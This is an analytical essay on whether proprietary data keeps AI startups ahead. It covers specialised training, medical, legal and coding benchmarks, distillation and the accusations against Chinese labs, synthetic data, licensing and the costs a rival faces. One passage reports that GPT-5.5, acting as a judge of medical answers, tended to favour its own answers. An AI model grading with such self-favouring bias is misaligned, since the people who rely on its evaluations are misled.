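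Reinforcement learning requires tasks and a way to score attempts at them, but not example answers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trained a model this way. The model attempts each task several times, and training compares each score with the average. If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training reinforces each success and discourages each failure by 0.5. If all four succeed, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A better base model can therefore make a startup's easier tasks useless for training. The method is also expensive, because each attempt at a programming task needs its own simulated computer, and Cursor built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of them at once.

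A product built on a general model can fall behind newer general models even if its maker changes none of the model's parameters. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares Doctorina, a product that questions patients and suggests diagnoses, with general models from the summer of 2026. Doctorina's main component ran on OpenAI's o3 and others ran on versions of GPT-5 from August 2025, while its competitors included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A medical company can't switch models quickly if it has to repeat its safety tests each time, so its product may still be running on a year-old model when it is compared with new ones.

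### What a model knows and what it must look up

A product can be better because its model was trained on useful data, but a stronger general model may match that advantage by learning the same things from other data. A product can also be better because it has access to records, such as a client's contracts or yesterday's court rulings. Even a very capable general model can't provide a contract's termination date without access to that information.

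The leading models in medicine no longer differ much in how well they know published material. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 319 questions in Chinese about clinical guidelines. The worst model got 311 right and the best got 318. A startup would gain almost nothing by training its model on the same guidelines.

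Access to records made a very large difference in law. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen general models on 413 questions that practising lawyers wrote about American law. The models first answered using web search and CourtListener, a database of court opinions, and then answered from memory. To count as correct, an answer had to meet all the lawyers' criteria and its citations had to pass a check.

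| Model | Correct with search tools | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 6.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.2% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 2.2% |

The weakest model with search tools beat the strongest without them. The strict scoring exaggerates the gap, because a model working from memory can easily get a web address wrong and had only one attempt at each answer. With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 63.0% of the available points from memory and 85.4% with tools. It can evidently recall a lot of law, but seldom everything a complete answer needs.

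However, the records in this experiment were open to anyone. They made each model much better, but they would give a startup no lead over a rival that could search the same sources. Private records could give it one. The closest test of this in law is *VLAIR* (2025), in which Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them.

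The three legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They scored six points higher for the quality of their sources, and Vals AI concluded that proprietary databases set products apart, even when they contain mostly public material. But ChatGPT had better sources on questions that needed the latest guidance, because it searched the open web, while legal products often search only their own databases, which can lack the newest records.

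The test took place in July 2025, and Vals AI expected the sourcing gap to narrow as more products adopted deeper web research. All the market leaders were missing, according to *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the test can't show what the largest private legal collections are worth. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the remaining products will look better than the average product. At least one participant was also a customer of Vals AI.

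Models with access to private databases still make mistakes. Drozdov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which commercial legal products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, though general models without such databases invented legal authorities far more often.

### Early specialists and stronger general models

Bloomberg, which sells financial data, made the best-known attempt to gain an advantage by training a model on specialised data. In March 2023 it presented BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Researchers later compared the two on public financial tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of headlines and answering questions about company accounts. GPT-4 did better on most of them, with no special financial training.

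GPT-4 was a stronger model in general, so the comparison doesn't show that financial text was useless. Bloomberg's collection was less exclusive than it sounds, since most of the financial text came from web pages. Bloomberg also tested its model on private tasks, where its own data might have helped more, but outsiders couldn't repeat those tests.

GPT-4 had a similar success in medicine with Medprompt, a set of prompting techniques. For each exam question, the system found similar questions with known answers and showed them to the model along with reasoning the model had written itself. It then asked the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and combined the results. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Medprompt showed that a general model could match or exceed models with specialised medical training on standard tests. The developers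 had adapted GPT-4 to the exam without retraining it.

Medical training helped when researchers compared models of the same generation. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), medically trained versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 beat the ordinary versions on every reasoning test and at every size. But in *BRIDGE* (2025), which compared 95 models on 87 clinical tasks, most medical models did worse than their general counterparts. *BRIDGE* attributes this partly to outdated base models and partly to training data that came mainly from journal articles rather than patient records.

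These findings are consistent with each other if medical training improves a model less than moving to a new generation of general models does. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* supports only part of that explanation. Most of the medical models it tested did no better than several general ones, but the paper warns that the models differed in age, size and overall ability, so the result doesn't show that medical training is ineffective. To test whether it is, researchers would have to give the newest general model the same medical training.

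Specialised models can still be cheaper than general ones or better at narrow tasks. MedGemma, Google's family of open-weight medical models, includes one with only 4 billion parameters. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that this model's computing cost was one five-hundredth of the most expensive competitor's, and that MedGemma models beat much larger general models on medical images. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma scored 78.5% overall, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and was better than nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. But it scored 81.7% on writing treatment plans, well behind the best general models.

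Training on a hospital's own labels can also help more than broad medical knowledge. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion parameters that was trained on one hospital's data to sort patients' messages. It beat a general model and a medical model that were both about seventy times its size. Neither large model was given the hospital's examples, though, so neither could have learned its administrative rules, such as which messages count as requests for a refill. Including those rules in the large models' instructions might have closed much of the gap.

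### Two medical contests with opposite results

In June 2026, researchers at the hospital system NYU Langone published a comparison of general models with two specialised products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the general models did better on all three measures. Two of these were public tests, and the study's peer reviewers objected that the general models may have seen the answers in training. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from doctors, and the general models did better on those too.

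Within weeks, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel et al., 2026) reported the opposite. Doctors compared unlabelled pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. All three general models could search the web. On accuracy, doctors preferred OpenEvidence to Claude Opus 4.8 in 38.1% of comparisons and to GPT-5.5 in 45.0%, and many of the rest were ties. On average across the three general models, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points for accuracy and 38.8 for the quality of its sources.

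The two studies differed in almost every way that could affect the result:

| | NYU Langone | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the doctors' questions | A corporate version of ChatGPT | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Graders | 12 doctors at one institution | 149 doctors in 36 states |
| Grading method | Each answer on its own, against set criteria | Two answers side by side |
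| Winner | General models | OpenEvidence |

In both studies, the winning side had supplied the questions. Doctors learn what a tool does well and ask it questions that suit it, so a sample of one product's queries probably favours that product. Feng and colleagues partly checked for this by repeating their comparison with questions from HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI developed. OpenEvidence still won, but its lead in accuracy fell from 24.7 points to 14.1.

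Both studies also faced complaints about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of seeking access to its system to help them build a competing product, and of publishing after it refused. The researchers say they made the required disclosures. In Feng and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors, though the researchers had no affiliation with the company and the statistician didn't know which system was which. Only 149 of the 12,000 doctors OpenEvidence emailed completed the evaluation, so they may not be typical. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was larger among its own users (33.8 points) than among other doctors (22.6).

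Zhao and colleagues ran a third comparison, using questions that did not come from either product's users. The two medical systems came first and second out of ten. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, earned 56.3% of the available points, OpenEvidence 44.9%, and the general model Kimi K3 44.6%. OpenEvidence was best at interpreting real laboratory reports but seventh on scenarios that stated the clinical question outright. Zhao and colleagues warn against generalising about medical systems from two examples, one of which they had to test through its website. They also found that longer answers from two of the general models earned more points, so part of any lead may come from length.

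### Coding companies that train their own models

The effect of specialised training is easier to see in coding, because several companies have published a model's scores before and after it. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor continued pretraining the model on a large dataset, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that resembled its customers' work. The training raised the model's score on CursorBench, Cursor's private test, from 36.0% to 61.3%, close to GPT-5.4's 63.9%.

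The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, was much smaller. Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% when Cursor tested it and 73.0% when Moonshot did. Cursor argues that public tests don't resemble its customers' work. A typical CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code and has a description of 390 characters. Typical tasks on the public tests Cursor examined require changing 7 to 10 lines and have descriptions at least three times as long. A model that has practised interpreting vague requests would do better on CursorBench, but Cursor chose both the practice tasks and the test.

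By July 2026, Moonshot's newer model had caught up. These are Cursor's own figures from a revised version of CursorBench:

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | $0.87 |
| Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 | 52.2% | $0.56 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7% | $1.92 |
| Composer 2.5, built on Kimi K2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Claude Fable 5, highest setting | 72.9% | $18.02 |

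Composer 2's lead over Moonshot's models lasted at most about four months. Cursor got ahead again by further training the old base model it had used for Composer 2. The Decoder reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Customers' behaviour may have helped Cursor decide which tasks to create, but the tasks themselves were largely machine-generated.

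Composer's main advantage over the best general models is its price. Claude Fable 5 at its highest setting costs $17.47 more per task and scores 9.7 points higher. If the score is the share of tasks done correctly, each additional success costs about $180, which is worth paying only when a failed task would cost more than that to fix. However, Cursor calculates these costs from list prices, and it sets the list price of Composer.

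Cursor's competitor Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also trains models on top of Moonshot's and has its own test, FrontierCode. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports FrontierCode scores of 42.3% for Cognition's model, 30.1% for Kimi K2.7 Code and 25.6% for Composer 2.5. Composer 2.5 beats Kimi K2.7 Code by 10.5 points on Cursor's test but loses to it by 4.5 points on Cognition's. The companies' figures also differ on a public test, SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2.5 scored 71.6% according to *SWE-1.7* and 79.8% according to The Decoder's report of its launch. A score depends on the software that runs the model as well as on the model, and each company knows its own software best.

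Cognition's results also suggest that specialised training adds less to a stronger base model. This table combines scores on FrontierCode 1.1 from Pan and colleagues, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026):

| Cognition's model | Base model | Base model's score | Score after Cognition's training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 Flash | Inkling-Small | 21.5% | 45.5% | 24.0 points |
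| SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 Code | 30.1% | 42.3% | 12.2 |
| SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 |

Moonshot had already given Kimi K3 extensive reinforcement learning for coding, which explains the pattern. But the pattern didn't hold on a harder test that Cognition released in October, with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's score dropped from 44.2% to 17.7% and SWE-2's from 50.0% to 23.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5's dropped only from 54.6% to 45.5%. SWE-2's lead over its base model was about the same on both tests, but its gap to Claude Opus 5.5 grew from under 5 points to almost 22, so most of the difference had not shown up on the older test. Specialisation probably didn't cause SWE-2's fall, because some general models fell almost as far.

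A month later, Cognition achieved much better results with the same base model, Kimi K3. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that its new model scored 41.3% on the harder test. The model beat Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 on most of the reported tests, including by 21.4 points on Cognition's own test, but lost to it by 9.7 points on Terminal-Bench 4.1, an outside test. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Cognition's model on every reported test. Cognition attributes much of the improvement in coding to training for general intelligence and long tasks, an unusual approach for a specialised model. Cursor has also moved towards general models. It joined SpaceX in August 2026 to get more computing power, and Cursor (2026) presents the general model Grok 4.6 as an early result of their work together.

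Coding companies have come close to the best general models at a much lower price, but only by retraining their models every few months. A startup that stops after one round of specialised training is unlikely to stay ahead for long.

### What experts contribute

A company with a large archive still needs experts to decide which tasks a model should practise, what counts as a correct result, how to label difficult cases and how to grade an attempt. FrontierCode draws on changes that programmers had already made to real projects. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the first version, more than 20 maintainers of such projects defined what they would accept. The experts often weren't satisfied with the original changes, and in 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project had adopted. A competitor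 with the complete archive but no experts would have trained or tested its models on the inferior versions.

Experts are expensive, but a well-funded competitor can hire them too. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks in the first FrontierCode, or over 6,000 hours in total. Drozdov and colleagues needed about four hours of lawyers' time for each question, or roughly 1,650 hours in total. At an assumed $300 an hour, the lawyers' time would cost about half a million dollars.

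Once experts have written the criteria, a model can apply them cheaply. Each question in *Legal Research Bench* has about nine criteria, such as whether the answer cites the controlling case. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of three lawyers on 87.4% of these judgments, while the lawyers agreed with one another on 83.4%. Zhao and colleagues found similarly good agreement between their automatic grader and doctors. But when Feng and colleagues asked general models to compare medical answers without such criteria, the models usually picked the same winner as the doctors but ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 tended to favour its own answers. The tasks aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that writing the criteria is the part that requires scarce expertise. A company with good criteria can use them to score millions of attempts in reinforcement learning.

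This suggests that expertise may substitute for a large dataset, but none of these tests measures how much of a product's success comes from expertise, because Cursor and Cognition changed their tasks, grading and amount of training at once. A clean test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same number of tasks, one with grading criteria written by specialists and the other with criteria written by generalists. Varying the number of tasks would then show how many extra ones make up for worse criteria.

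Chavez, a venture investor, argues in *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore* (2026) that AI developers have used up most of the public internet and now mainly want companies' know-how, which they can learn about by watching how people use their products. Chavez also runs a company that sells privacy software. The essay doesn't show that know-how is worth more than data, but it does point out a risk for startups, which is that a supplier may learn what to build next by seeing which tasks its customers find valuable. Whether the supplier may use what it sees depends largely on the contract.

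### What the tests leave out

Public tests let outsiders check a company's claims, but their questions leak into training data. Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, after finding that models could reproduce solutions from memory. Private tests such as CursorBench avoid leaks, but buyers have to trust the company that wrote them. *Legal Research Bench* compromises by publishing five questions and the software that runs the test, while keeping the other 408 questions secret.

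Most tests also ask a single question and grade a single answer. Vals AI allowed no follow-up questions and used none of the legal products' workflow features, which might include checking all 50 states' laws in turn. A law firm may buy a product mainly for such features, or because it works with the software where the firm already keeps its documents. These advantages don't necessarily depend on data, and a rival could copy some of them, but they affect sales as much as a few points of accuracy do.

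Trust is equally hard to measure. Feng and colleagues randomly assigned a third of the doctors to see each answer's citations as well as its text. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was 24.7 points among doctors who saw only the text and 35.7 among those who also saw citations. Its lead on how easy an answer was to verify rose from 26.2 points to 59.7. The citations may have helped doctors recognise a correct answer, or they may just have made the answer look authoritative or revealed which system wrote it. A startup benefits in all three cases, but its customers make better decisions only in the first.

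Nobody yet knows whether any of these products improves patients' health. Spichak quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, who considers the evidence insufficient for any of them. Doctors can use more than one. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston teaching centre, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model for a second opinion.

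## Experiments and records of rivals closing a data gap

Specialised training keeps a startup ahead only while competitors lack a substitute for its training data. They can train on answers from the startup's product, generate examples with a model, license similar records, or pay experts to write new ones. All four methods take money and time, and the cost of the cheapest one that works limits the value of the original data.

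### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a follower train on a stronger model's answers by paying for the answers rather than for whatever made them good. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, a former Alibaba engineer said the method was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models.

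Early copies were much worse than they looked. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers who compared answers blind rated about 70% of the copy's as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the copies had mainly learned to sound like ChatGPT. On a test of factual questions, the broad training made them worse:

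| Training on ChatGPT's output | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 examples resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

After training on a few thousand relevant examples, the larger model closed 7 of the 11 points between its score and ChatGPT's 31. ChatGPT wrote those examples, starting from ten sample questions. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form, since Gudibande and colleagues think fine-tuning mostly helps a model use what it already knows.

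Copying worked for one narrow task, which puts application startups at risk because their rivals can rent the same base model. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that companies with much stronger base models were well protected, while those relying on off-the-shelf models and proprietary fine-tuning data might be easier to imitate.

### Copying skill and copying facts

Distillation has worked much better since 2025, when developers began training on reasoning as well as answers. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 million examples of another model working through problems. It was tested on questions with right answers, where a confident tone can't raise the score. Its score rose from 8% to 53% on a mathematics competition, from 16% to 52% on programming problems, and from 25% to 54% on difficult science questions.

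*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) did the same for agents, which carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. Training on 100,000 recorded attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score across seven tests from 22.8% to 44.8%. Two of the tests, on medical records and financial research, were not used to design the training. The model still improved from 6.8% to 47.8% on the medical test and from 9.3% to 44.0% on the financial one.

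A model trained on another model's answers learns more when the training data includes the reasoning behind them. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open model scored 3% on school arithmetic problems after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on the reasoning of commercial models. On harder mathematics, the difference was only 1 to 5 points. Developers therefore have a reason to hide their models' reasoning, though training on summaries of it also helped the small model.

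On-policy distillation, a common way to train a student model from a teacher model, passes on skills more easily than facts. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) made up facts by filling tables with random digits, which a model could memorise but not work out. The skill was combining known entries in a new pattern of steps. They taught some teachers extra facts and others the extra skill. Students of the skilled teachers solved 79% of problems with patterns they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the teachers with extra facts answered only 13% of direct questions about those facts correctly.

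The training method explains much of this result. The student writes an answer and the teacher scores each word in it, so the student learns little about a fact it never produces. When Tang and Yang changed the training to penalise the student for giving a low probability to words the teacher rated likely, the student learned many more facts. Both versions need the teacher's probability for every possible next word. Companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide these probabilities, so a rival normally has only the text.

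A model can also gain some knowledge from another model's text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes student models trained on the outputs of teacher models, which had been trained on a test's questions. One student's score on that test rose from 29.3% to 35.9%, although it never saw the questions. A copied model's score on a public test may therefore overstate its ability if its teacher was trained on the test's questions.

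The number of examples a rival needs depends on the task and the model it starts with. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples scored 60% on hard science questions, matching a model of the same size trained on far more examples. On competition mathematics, it scored 37%, while the other model scored 83%. The 7-billion-parameter version did badly on both tests.

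*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that imitation also tends to degrade as tasks get longer. A model trained only on examples of successful work has had little practice recovering from its own mistakes. If a teacher model gets 99.9% of steps right and its copy gets 99%, and neither can recover from an error, the teacher finishes 90% of 100-step tasks and the copy 37%. Raoof and colleagues' results show that imitation still helps a weak model a great deal on long tasks.

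### A worse copy at a lower price

A copy can take customers from the original even if it is worse. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models a follower that buys n tokens of the leader's output at the leader's price and reaches a quality of q − k/n^t, where k and t describe how well the follower learns. The ceiling, q, is below the leader's quality, so the follower's product is always worse.

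Suppose the value customers place on the leader's product is spread evenly from $0 to $100 a month, and the leader charges $50. Half of them buy it. A follower with 60% of the quality then enters and earns the most revenue by charging $15. Only customers who value the leader's product at more than $87.50 still prefer it, so the leader's share falls from 50% to 12.5%, while the follower serves 62.5%. Many of the follower's customers previously bought nothing.

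The model holds the leader's price fixed, but a real leader would probably cut it. Sen and colleagues suggest that the leader could also distil its own product into a cheaper version. If the leader can detect copying, a large enough penalty stops it, but customers then face a monopoly again.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

The largest alleged cases of distillation involve foundation models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory in September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies said it substantially shortened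 development and cut its cost.

Sources disagree about how much distillation narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reports.

The number of exchanges that Anthropic reported varies widely by company. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, analyzes the figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* DeepSeek had about 150,000 exchanges, which Lambert considers negligible for training a large model. Moonshot had 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million. Lambert estimates that these came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's main training sets. That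 is enough to improve a model meaningfully, but later training relies on reinforcement learning, which can't use another model's attempts.

Beren Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, makes a similar argument and points out that DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model with reinforcement learning alone. Copied examples sped up the start of that process but were not necessary for it.

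Some of the agencies' details are also questionable. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had an effect. They also list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, though GPT-5 came out months after the original R1, so it could only have helped with later versions.

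Everyone in this argument has a stake in the outcome. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, Lambert builds open models, and Millidge's company, Zyphra, uses distillation itself. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the copied data, and none of the six companies has published such a test. Distillation probably saved them time and money, but the evidence doesn't show that they would have been far behind without it.

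One motive for copying supports the view that data is valuable. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, based partly on visits to the labs, describes distillation as a shortcut for independent developers that have no large business to supply them with usage data. It argues that developers inside technology giants need the shortcut less. The three companies that Anthropic named fit this argument, but the agencies later also named Alibaba, a technology giant.

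American developers also build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. The American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Thinking Machines had a lawful way to do this because Kimi's weights are open.

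### What a product's answers leave out

A rival that pays for a contract-review product can see which clauses it flags and what rewrites it suggests. With enough examples, the rival can imitate those judgments. But it can't see other clients' contracts, lawyers' corrections to earlier drafts, or which clauses later led to lawsuits. A product that quotes from a private archive exposes more of its data, because each quotation is part of the archive.

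The rival also needs good prompts, which Lambert says are often the hardest part of a training set to get, especially when each needs a simulated environment for training the model. A startup's log of real customer requests may therefore protect it better than its answers do. A rival can invent requests, as Gudibande and colleagues did from ten examples, but it will miss the unusual ones that only real customers send.

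Startups can make bulk copying harder by limiting each account's queries or by hiding the product's reasoning. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. Altered answers could harm customers whom the company wrongly suspects, which matters more for a product that reviews contracts than for one that recommends films.

### Making synthetic data

Synthetic data is expensive to set up, because a company must decide what to generate and how to check it, but each additional thousand examples costs little more than the computing time. Raoof and colleagues needed 160 hours of processor time to train a small model on 10,000 examples, or about $480 at an assumed $3 an hour. Finding a good way to generate the data took more work. They tried 95 sources of tasks, and the resulting models scored between zero and 32% on one programming test.

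In the best-controlled comparison, machine-written questions did about as well as human-written ones in some subjects. Guha and colleagues trained the same model separately on 31,600 questions from each of dozens of sources, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the answers. In mathematics, the model averaged 58.8 with the best machine-written source, 58.5 with the best human-written source and 38.6 with the worst source. In programming, the best questions came from human forums and competitions. A rival can evidently use mach ine-written questions for part of its data, but it needs a way to tell good sources from bad ones.

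The comparison covers only subjects where much of the knowledge is public. A model can write a plausible physics problem because it was trained on thousands of them. It was not trained on a particular factory's maintenance records, so it can imitate their format but has no data on how often that factory's pumps fail. Air Street Press (2024), an investor's publication, describes synthetic data as a supplement to real data and warns that models trained on it can learn the quirks of whatever generated it.

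Reusing the same material brings less and less benefit. Guha and colleagues made a dataset 16 times larger by having the teacher answer each question repeatedly, and the larger dataset improved their model. But Raoof and colleagues found diminishing returns in their largest runs when they kept drawing on the same few sources, and had to add new ones. They also had a model rewrite tasks to make them harder or clearer, but none of the rewritten versions reliably beat the originals.

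Quality can fall further when each model learns only from the output of the one before. Suppose an archive of 10,000 machine records contains one example of a rare fault. Each model learns the frequencies in its training data perfectly and generates 10,000 new records, which become the next model's only training data. The fault has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round and a 73% chance of disappearing by the fifth. Once it is gone, no later model can learn it. A company that owns the original archive can prevent this by including it in every round, which a rival without the archive can't do.

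### Buying data

Licensing gets a rival real records without waiting for customers to produce them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, collected 24 deals from public announcements, company filings and press reports. The prices vary widely:

| Seller | Data | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | News archive, to OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years |
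| Tempus | Anonymised patient and genetic data | $200 million over three years |
| Reddit | Users' posts, to Google | About $60 million a year |
| Wiley | Scientific publications | $23 million |
| HarperCollins | Non-fiction books, to Microsoft | $5,000 a title |
| Independent creators | Video footage | $1 to $4 a minute |
| Freepik | About 200 million images | 2 to 4 cents an image |

These prices are at best a rough guide for startups, because most of the buyers are very large companies and many smaller deals are undisclosed. Still, a startup can afford some kinds of data. A hundred thousand images would cost at most $4,000 at Freepik's rates, while 500 books would cost $2.5 million at HarperCollins's price.

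The market for data works badly because a buyer can't judge data without examining it, and a buyer who has examined it may already have a copy. Sellers offer samples, but these may be better than the rest. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that even careful inspection can't confirm that the seller has the right to sell. Air Street Press found in 2024 that online data marketplaces, which were supposed to make buying easier, had never really taken off. Startups still had to clean and filter what they bought, and many preferred to build their own datasets.

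A startup that licenses its own records to a competitor gives up its exclusivity for good, even if the licence lasts one year. The buyer can delete the files, but any model it has trained on them keeps what it learned. Copies also spread. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training*, posted 1.4 million problems with model-written solutions for anyone to download, and nobody can recall all the copies.

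Exclusive licences exist, but the seller has to give up other customers. A hospital that could license its records to five companies at $200,000 each would want more than $1 million to deal with only one. A startup that buys exclusivity therefore pays for much of the advantage's value in advance.

### Paying experts to create data

A company can commission records that nobody has. Mercor, which connects AI developers with specialists, was earning revenue at a rate of $450 million a year by September 2025, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. It typically charges the expert's hourly rate plus a fee for coordination and checking. Earlier in 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, another supplier of training data. Millidge wrote in June 2026 that such suppliers were earning billions of dollars by having specialists in subjects such as medicine and finance solve problems and write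 down their reasoning.

Millidge compares hiring experts to distillation with people as the teachers. At $300 an hour, the experts' time would cost about $1,200 for each question in *Legal Research Bench* and over $12,000 for each FrontierCode task. Millidge says that models provide much of the same quality far more cheaply, and that Chinese developers could hire domestic experts if they lost access to American models.

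Rivals may take a while to close a gap in expert data. Interconnected recounts a meeting with a Chinese research team that had tried local data suppliers and found their work too unreliable to use. But the same essay describes supplying expert data as a low-margin business that is easy to enter, so demand should eventually attract better suppliers. If so, a startup whose data consists of experts' judgments has little protection, because a rival can hire similar people. It has more protection if only a handful of people in the world can do the work, or if its experts have agreed not to work for competitors.

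Experts can supply only what they know. A cardiologist can explain how to read a scan, but doesn't know which of 10,000 strangers had a heart attack within five years.

### Pricing the four routes

A hypothetical example shows how these costs limit the value of a data moat. A contract-review startup has spent three years collecting 100,000 clauses corrected by its clients' lawyers. A rival with the same foundation model wants to match the product. It has two engineers, who each cost $20,000 a month, and can hire lawyers for $300 an hour.

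| Route | What the rival pays for | Cost | Time | Good enough for customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 20,000 answers at $0.50; two months of engineering; a 10% risk of losing a $2 million lawsuit | $290,000 | 2 months | Yes |
| Synthetic data | 100,000 examples at $0.05; three months of engineering; lawyers' checks on 1,000 examples at $50 | $175,000 | 3 months | No |
| Licensed data | 20,000 contracts at $20; six months of negotiation; three months of engineering | $520,000 | 9 months | Yes |
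| Expert-made data | 5,000 clauses at $100; a 30% supplier's fee; one month of engineering | $690,000 | 4 months | Yes |

Synthetic data is the cheapest option for a rival, but it doesn't produce an adequate product, so by itself it doesn't limit the value of the startup's data advantage. Distillation is the cheapest option that produces an adequate product. If each month without the product costs the rival $100,000 in lost profit, distillation costs it $490,000 in total. The rival should pay no more than $490,000 for the startup's data, even if the startup spent $5 million collecting it.

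If the rival rules out distillation because the startup's contract forbids it, expert-made data costs $1.09 million including the delay, and licensed data costs $1.42 million, although the licence looked cheaper at first. A mixture of synthetic and expert-made data might cost less. If synthetic data could handle the common clauses and experts wrote 1,500 difficult ones at $130 each, the total would be $370,000 before the delay. With a four-month delay, the maximum value of the startup's data would fall to $770,000.

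The time each route takes also limits how long the startup's lead can last once a rival starts work. The startup keeps collecting data in the meantime, but at its average rate it would add only about 11% to its dataset in four months. With the exponent of 0.3 that Hestness and colleagues measured for speech recognition, the extra data would reduce its removable error by about 3%.

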